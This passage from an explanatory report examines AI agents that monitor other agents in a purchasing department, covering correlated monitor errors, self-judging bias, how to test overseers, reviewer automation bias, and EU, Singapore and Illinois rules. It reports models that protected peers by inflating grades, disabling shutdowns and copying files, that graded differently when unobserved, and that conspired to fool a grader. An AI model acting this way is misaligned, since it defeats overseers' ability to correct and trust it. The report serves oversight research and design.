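| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A department that assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.5 would miss three times as many bad runs as it expected. The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor. If the payment agent and the monitor would each accept 20% of forged bank letters, between 4% and 20% of the forgeries will get past both, depending on how often they accept the same ones.

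### How similar the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
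| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Changing supplier may therefore provide less independence than a company would hope.

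The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often they got the same question wrong, so it is not a value for ρ. A monitor that either flags a run or doesn't can miss a bad run in only one way, so the figure that matters is how often both models are wrong on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to ρ, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

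CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Subtracting expected agreement from observed agreement prevents two good models from counting as similar just because both are usually right.

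The two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 each judge 80% of the bad runs correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of those runs (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). They actually agree on 84% (both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%). CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which equals the correlation in this simple case.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and they find this worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot.

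They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation was due to the similar models also being more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

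Kim and colleagues explain that even a judge that shows no favouritism marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. They recommend checking each judge against known answers separately for each model it evaluates.

Neither study tested monitors that read agents' traces, and the models are now old. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Exam questions may exaggerate the problem for a purchasing department, because a monitor that has both the order and the invoice can compare the two amounts without already knowing the answer. The results are more relevant to judgements such as whether a bank letter looks genuine.

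### Models that judge their own work

In many products, the model that performs an action also judges whether it was safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well this works with ten models, mostly on coding and tool-use tasks. In one arrangement, the model reviewed an action in a fresh conversation. In the others, it rated an action in the same conversation where it had taken it, or appeared to have taken it.

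In the coding test, a model rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time when it rated them in a fresh conversation. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, and to 92% when it rated the code in its next reply. Ratings rose most for faulty code. In another test, models became five times more likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking it. Letting the model reason more did not reliably help.

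Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, but it mattered whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier work. A simple remedy is therefore to copy the trace into a new conversation and ask for the review there, although a follow-up question in the same conversation is easier for developers to build and can be cheaper to run.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a run with hundreds of steps. Their results are a good reason not to let the payment agent approve its own payments, but much weaker evidence against a separate monitor that uses the same model.

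Other researchers have studied self-preference, a model's tendency to pick its own answer too often when choosing between two. It is hard to measure because a model that cannot solve a problem will probably also judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses this by comparing the results with similar cases without the judge's own answer. With this comparison, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

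*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this and related work, and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems. That seems a little strong, since about half of the examples survived the check. The review also describes competing explanations for a real preference: models may recognise their own writing, or they may favour any text they find predictable. If the second is correct, using a different model from the same family may not help much, since its writing is likely to be predictable too.

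It is still unclear how far this affects audits of agents. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

### Models that protected other models

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz placed seven models in a fictional company. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model being shut down. Nobody had asked the models to prevent a shutdown.

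All seven models tested protected another model at significant rates. Some raised its scores, and others interfered with its shutdown or copied its files to another server. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had previously worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. In some cases, a model graded accurately when it thought people were watching and changed the scores when it thought they were not.

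One objection is that these situations were artificial. In March, Google DeepMind reported that earlier cases of models protecting themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important their goal was. The behaviour nearly disappeared without that language, which companies almost never use. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The researchers also ran one scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's files.

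This answers the objection about prompts and software, but the situation remains unusual. The models could learn from documents that an honest grade would end another model's existence, and sometimes that they had worked well with it before. A purchasing monitor scores a trace, and the usual consequence is a delayed payment. Song's team does not know why the models behaved as they did. If the models were acting out a dramatic story, invoices would be much less likely to prompt the same behaviour.

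The department can make its setup even less like the experiment by not telling the monitor what happens to an agent that performs badly, and by not letting the monitor and the agent exchange messages. The models in the experiment protected uncooperative partners too, but they protected trusted ones much more. An AI manager that works with the same agents every day, like the one in Anthropic's shop, is closer to the experiment than a monitor that starts fresh with each trace.

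Text in a trace can also sway the model that reads it, so an overseer should have no more authority than its job requires.

### The strongest model or a different one

A more capable model usually makes a better monitor. The newest models caught nearly all the reward hacking in METR's labelled runs, while a weak model may not understand what a skilled agent did. But a stronger model may make errors more like those of the strong agents it watches, and it would be better at hiding a deliberate failure. Using a weaker model doesn't rule out deliberate failures, since smaller models such as Gemini 3 Flash also protected other models in the Berkeley experiments.

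Weaker models can still be right where stronger ones are wrong. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models on 15 language tasks and compared them with larger ones. After training on the correct answers, the larger models averaged about 86%. Adding the small models' correct answers would have raised the possible score to about 89%.

The best choice of monitor can therefore depend on whether it works alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the department's first monitor misses 20 of 100 bad runs, and the department is considering two candidates for a second.

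| Candidate | Bad runs it misses alone | Of the first monitor's 20 misses, how many it catches | Runs both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, similar to the first | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Weaker model, built differently | 30 | 14 | 6 |

The strong model is the better choice if the department can afford only one monitor. The weaker model is a better second monitor because it catches more of what the first one missed, though it might also raise more false alarms, which the table doesn't show.

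A sensible approach is to use the most accurate affordable model as the main monitor and to choose any second monitor by testing what it adds. A different brand or design is only a rough guide to that. Goel and colleagues found signs that even models with quite different architectures may make errors that are too similar.

### The case for another vendor

Gartner advises keeping guardian agents independent of any one platform, and there are good reasons to do so. A company that sells working agents has little incentive to draw attention to their failures, and its monitoring may not cover agents from other suppliers. In its explainer for managers, Gartner also expects systems of agents to cross organisational boundaries, where no single platform would monitor everything.

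However, products from different vendors may run on the same model. The department might buy its payment agent from one company and its monitor from another, when both companies rent the same model from an AI laboratory. The monitor would be commercially independent but could still accept the same forged letters as the payment agent. Conversely, a platform can run its own monitor on a competitor's model. Buyers should therefore ask which model the monitor uses and whether the vendor will tell them before changing it.

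The advice also comes from companies with something to sell, such as Gartner, which sells research. *Who Polices The AI Police?*, a newsletter article, lists IBM among the companies that sell monitoring, and IBM also makes agents. Apollo Research sells Watcher, but it has also tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo's September test of OpenAI's system found vulnerabilities, which the two companies are working to fix. This experience probably makes Apollo better at building monitors, but also gives it a commercial interest in showing that other companies' monitors fail.

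These interests don't make the argument for a neutral vendor wrong. But a company still needs a measured detection rate, not just a claim of independence, and it has to decide who inside the organisation controls the monitor. Gartner suggests starting with processes that need oversight but are not critical to the business.

### Willison's case for ordinary logs

Simon Willison doubts that companies should rely on AI monitors at all. Cadena 3 reports his warning that a malicious agent might try to deceive an AI it suspects of watching it. He pointed to the OpenAI incident, in which agents conspired to fool an AI grader. He proposes detailed logs and conventional tools instead, with a focus on network activity, according to Inc. Russia.

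A network log records which computer contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. The payment agent should need to contact only the accounts system and the bank, so a simple rule can flag or block everything else. Nothing the agent writes can create an exception to that rule, and the rule does not have a language model's blind spots.

In a July blog post about the attack on Hugging Face, Willison (2026) wondered why OpenAI had not noticed the breach, since he would have expected it to watch network traffic closely. He quoted the commentator Martin Alderson, who thought OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once. If so, unusual connections would have been harder to spot, so network logs can also become too large to check without good rules. Cadena 3 quotes Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, as saying little of this is new to security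 specialists.

Willison is right about connections that should never happen, but a network log cannot distinguish a correct €6,000 payment from an incorrect one, because both go from the same agent to the same bank. Fixed rules on the accounts data can catch some incorrect payments, such as those missing an approval. Neither check would show that the research agent had persuaded the payment agent to accept a doubtful invoice, so someone or something also has to read the agents' messages.

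Other companies are looking for evidence harder to fake than an agent's behaviour. According to Inc. Russia, Goodfire uses small classifiers to read a model's internal activity. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers an agent's written reasoning the clearest sign of trouble. But Cadena 3 reports that access to this reasoning may be shrinking, partly because AI companies hide it to stop competitors from copying their models. If that continues, network logs will become more important.

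### How to test an overseer

The most direct test is to plant cases whose answers are known. The department could copy some of its real traces, remove an approval from one, split an order in another and change a bank account in a third. It would then mix the altered copies with ordinary traces and count how many of the altered ones the monitor flags. Someone who did not build the monitor should write the cases, and none of them should reach the live payment system.

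If the monitor catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its detection rate is 80%, but the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. Planting the same cases for two monitors also shows how much their errors overlap. If each misses 20 out of 100, the department can count how many both miss and see whether the number is closer to four or to 12.

The monitor has to receive planted cases exactly as it would receive real ones. Khullar and colleagues found that fixed examples can hide self-attribution bias. When a different model rated the code in the formats that had caused problems, it still ranked working code above faulty code 99% of the time. A company that tested its self-checking agent only on other models' work would therefore overestimate how well the agent checks its own. Editing a trace can also leave signs of the change, so some test cases should come from agents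 set up to make the mistake themselves in a simulation.

People should also review some real runs without seeing the monitor's score or explanation, which might influence them. These should include unflagged runs and runs whose alerts staff have dismissed, since Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some alerts. Choosing unflagged runs at random is inefficient. In the earlier example, 20 of the 94,925 runs that raised no alert were bad, so a reviewer who read 500 at random would have a 90% chance of finding none of them. Concentrating on risky runs, such as payments to recently changed accounts, is better.

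Another approach is to have a different model read the same runs and send any disagreements to a person. This can reveal mistakes cheaply, but agreement is weak evidence that the monitors are right. The two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 agree on 84% of bad runs, compared with 68% for unrelated monitors, but both miss three times as many of those runs. Choosing monitors by agreement rate alone would therefore favor the worse pair.

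*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that AI judges share. When they rated how wordy a model's answers were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Using several AI judges or checking that they agree would not reveal this difference, but comparing them with people did.

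The department should repeat these tests whenever it changes the monitor's model, its instructions or the agents it watches. Running the old and new versions on the same cases shows which cases the old version caught and the new one misses, even if their totals look similar. Refusals count as misses. The department also needs to hold some cases back from developers, because a case is no longer a fair test once they have used it to improve the monitor's instructions.

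### Rare and deliberate failures

A monitor that catches all 50 planted cases could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones. The result also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, but the main reason to use an AI overseer is to catch failures nobody foresaw.

Deliberate failures are harder still to rule out. A monitor that can recognise a test might catch every planted case and then ignore a real one, and more tests of the same kind would not expose this. Some models in the Berkeley experiments changed their grading when they thought nobody was watching. More realistic planted cases help, but they would still miss a failure that occurs only in rare circumstances, such as when an alert would shut down a particular model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors could not reliably identify underperforming models even when they were looking for them.

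There is little evidence that monitors fail deliberately in ordinary office work. The department can still guard against this by keeping the €10,000 limit in the gate, where it holds even if the monitor raises no alert.

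## What people must still decide, and what the law asks

An alert helps only if somebody has the time to read it properly and the authority to act on it. A monitor can run all night, but the purchasing department has a limited number of reviewers. Some decisions would also belong to people even if the monitor never made a mistake.

### Four reviewers or eight

If the 100,000 runs in the earlier example are one month's work, the monitor raises 5,075 alerts a month, or about 242 on each of 21 working days. The table assumes a reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts.

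| Minutes per alert | Alerts one reviewer can handle in a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 2 |
| 5.8 | 62 | 4 |
| 10.8 | 33 | 8 |

The two longer times come from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which people checked a coding agent's work. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a hidden defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. These times include getting the agent to write the code and repairing any defects, so they do not prove that checking more slowly catches more defects. Still, a manager who budgets for four reviewers is probably assuming that they will hurry.

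Most of that work would be checking false alarms. With eight reviewers, each would see a true alert about every other day, and someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that false alarms often lead people to stop relying on an automated aid at all. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% suffer from burnout, though alerts are unlikely to be the only cause.

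Reducing false alarms may therefore help more than hiring. Adding a second monitor whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would cut the queue to about 314 alerts a month, or 15 a day. One person could review a day's alerts in under three hours, spending 10.8 minutes on each. However, the two monitors together would miss 16 more bad runs a month than the first one alone.

The choice of working agent also affects the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's. Over 100,000 cases, that is 9,600 more reviews, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss.

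### How often reviewers miss an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may accept a monitor's wrong explanation or assume that a run without an alert was fine.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

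Programming skill helped participants fix hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also did better in the second half, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. But their alertness seems to have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

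*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people each checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. This is a problem for a purchasing department, because ordinary software can find most wrong digits and the cases left for people will tend to be the harder ones.

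People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This led them to reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. A company that demands a written reason only for blocked payments should likewise expect its reviewers to block fewer payments and let some bad ones through.

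These participants had little at stake, so the results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on their usual work. An accountant who knows the suppliers may therefore do much better than a paid volunteer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, concludes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

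Expertise does not always protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance. The department's monitor could therefore show a reviewer the order and the invoice side by side, and reveal its severity score only after the reviewer has recorded a view. This takes longer, so it may be worth doing only for large payments.

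### Decisions for a named person

An agent can reasonably make a decision if somebody has already settled what counts as the right answer and a mistake is easy to correct. It can sort alerts, fetch invoices, apply the €10,000 limit or hold a payment until the next morning. The decisions in the table don't meet that test, and the department should reserve them for a named person.

| Decision | What an agent can prepare | What the person decides |
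|---|---|---|
| Accepting a risk | An estimate of how many bad payments a higher alert threshold would miss | Whether the company will bear those losses |
| Granting an exception | The contract, the supplier's history and earlier exceptions | Whether this supplier deserves treatment that others don't get |
| Interpreting an unclear rule | The possible readings, and how each would classify last quarter's orders | Which reading the company will follow and defend |
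| Signing a statement to an authority | A draft with a source record for every sentence | Whether the statement is true and complete enough to sign |

Better models would do little to change what people must decide. An agent may estimate accurately how many forged invoices will get through, but a person still has to accept the loss and explain it to the board. An agent has no money or job to lose, and it cannot answer a regulator's questions on the company's behalf as a director can.

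Some of these decisions look like technical settings. An engineer who raises the alert threshold from 6 to 7 to shorten the queue accepts the risk of every case that scores 6. The department should require the person responsible for that risk to approve the change.

### An overseeing agent in each of the three lines

Internal auditors use the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model to divide responsibility for risk. The first line runs the work and manages its risks day to day. The second line sets risk policy and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board. AI agents used for oversight can work in all three lines.

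| Line | Who | What an overseeing agent could do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Purchasing | Run the gate that holds orders above the limit | Head of purchasing |
| Second | Risk and compliance | Read purchasing's traces and raise alerts | Head of risk |
| Third | Internal audit | Retest a quarter's orders and plant test cases for the monitor | Head of internal audit |

An agent's place in the model depends on who controls the agent. If Eva Horak, the head of purchasing, can change the monitor's threshold or close its alerts, the monitor belongs to purchasing, even if the risk department pays for it. For the same reason, internal audit should not rely on the monitor's own reports to judge it.

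The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable for it, a technology risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors the system. Staff must check and approve a draft before using it. The example does not show how well they check the drafts.

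### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The duties on logging and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. A purchasing department's agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would, because employment is one of the areas where the Act lists high-risk uses, along with biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services.

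The duties for systems in these areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 14*, and on the May 2026 version of its *Article 26*. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the articles do not mention agents that oversee other agents.

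| Provision | What it requires | Could an overseeing agent fulfil it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Software does the recording; the article names no reader |
| Article 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Not alone, but it could help them |
| Article 14(5) | At least two people separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | No |
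| Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use where necessary | Probably part of it; the text is silent on tools |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Yes, as storage needs no judgement |

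Article 14 is the hardest to apply. Suppose an agent rejects 2,000 job applicants a week, and a monitor refers 40 of those rejections to a recruiter. This might be enough, because the Act makes oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and does not require a person to check every result. But the recruiter must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", which they cannot do in practice for the 1,960 rejections they never learn about. The Act does not specify how many cases a person has to see. A cautious company would let recruiters open any rejection and have them read a random sample of those the monitor did not refer.

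Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this between providers and deployers, and how hard the duty is to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time a recruiter has for each case. Article 26's requirement of "necessary support" arguably covers that time, though it doesn't specify an amount.

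Proving that oversight works will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. For example, a log showing that a recruiter clicked "confirm" would be more useful if it also showed whether she had opened the application.

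### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 as a best-practice guide, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

Singapore's text is the most open to AI overseers. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, and it recommends automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents. But this monitoring should complement human oversight, and people should still approve actions at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should deny it by default.

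An overseeing agent would therefore fall short of the framework on its own but fit it well when combined with human checkpoints. IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, but also suggests letting users require approval only for purchases above a certain amount, similar to the €10,000 rule. The guidance on human oversight sets no minimum detection rate for monitoring agents and does not specify who should check them.

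It does recommend checking the human reviewers. A company can track how often they override an agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and very fast responses may mean that they approve without reading. Neither figure is conclusive. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a careful reviewer and one who refuses 1% at random will have the same override rate. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Asking for a justification either way avoids the problem in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, where only rejections took extra work.

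### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's law, SB 315, instead targets the companies that build the largest models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on the safety of such models, but Illinois was the first state to require independent annual audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

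A developer therefore cannot meet this duty by having its own monitor check its records. It is less clear how much of the work the outside auditor could give to AI agents. The audit report must list the personnel involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methodology and carry the lead auditor's signature. These requirements imply that people are responsible for the audit, but the audit provisions do not mention AI tools. An auditor could probably use agents to search records if the report described their use.

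The provisions also leave open whether an auditor may use the developer's own model, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The free credits those investigators received might count as a financial interest, a term the Act does not define.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that give them a reasonable belief that it happened. Such incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If a monitor flags such a case on Friday evening and nobody opens the alert until Tuesday, it is unclear from the law's text when the 72 hours began, so a developer would be unwise to count from Tuesday.

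### Who pays when the monitor is wrong

None of these provisions deals specifically with mistakes by an overseeing agent. The EU and Illinois texts place their duties on companies, so a company can hardly excuse a breach by blaming its monitoring agent. Illinois can impose civil penalties, but its law does not let private individuals sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Who bears an ordinary loss depends on contracts and national law. Suppose the monitor accepts a forged letter and the department pays €6,000 to a fraudster. The real supplier will normally still expect its money. The department cannot recover anything from the monitor, which owns nothing, and any claim against the vendor depends largely on what the vendor promised.

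IMDA advises companies to include terms such as performance guarantees in their contracts with outside providers. A contract for a monitoring agent could require a minimum detection rate on agreed test cases, notice before the vendor changes the model, and access to the records needed to reconstruct a failure. A guaranteed detection rate would not cover every loss, because a vendor that promises to catch 80% of bad payments can miss one without breaching the contract.

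Inside the company, it is fair to blame the reviewer who dismissed an alert only if the reviewer had enough time, could see the relevant records and had authority to stop the payment. If a manager allowed only two minutes per alert, more of the responsibility belongs to the manager.

### Supervising the overseers

Having overseeing agents check individual actions while people supervise those agents costs much less than having people check every order. But this supervision could become nominal, with a manager opening a dashboard once a month, seeing that every figure is green, and signing off.

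The objection is a good one, but people can also end up reviewing each action in name only. In Anthropic's test, the people who approved commands one at a time let most of the dangerous ones through. It matters more whether the supervisors do anything that would reveal a failure, including their own. One person's week might look like this.

| Work | Cases |
|---|---|
| Alerts that remain after the second monitor | 75 |
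| Unflagged payments to new or recently changed accounts | 50 |
| Planted cases with known answers | 25 |

At 10.8 minutes each, the 150 cases take 27 hours. Someone other than the supervisor prepares the planted cases and mixes them with the others. If the supervisor catches only ten of the 25 planted cases, the department knows that the supervision is weak, however confident the supervisor feels. Telling the supervisor about each miss immediately might also improve attention, since participants in the coding experiment found more hidden defects just after a visible failure. That evidence is thin because it comes from 35 tasks.

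This arrangement seems better than reviewing every order, as long as people still individually approve exceptions and spending above €10,000. It also needs a limit on the supervisor's workload. If 300 alerts arrive in a week instead of 75, the agents should make fewer payments until somebody has read the alerts. Otherwise the supervisor will have to spend less time on each case.
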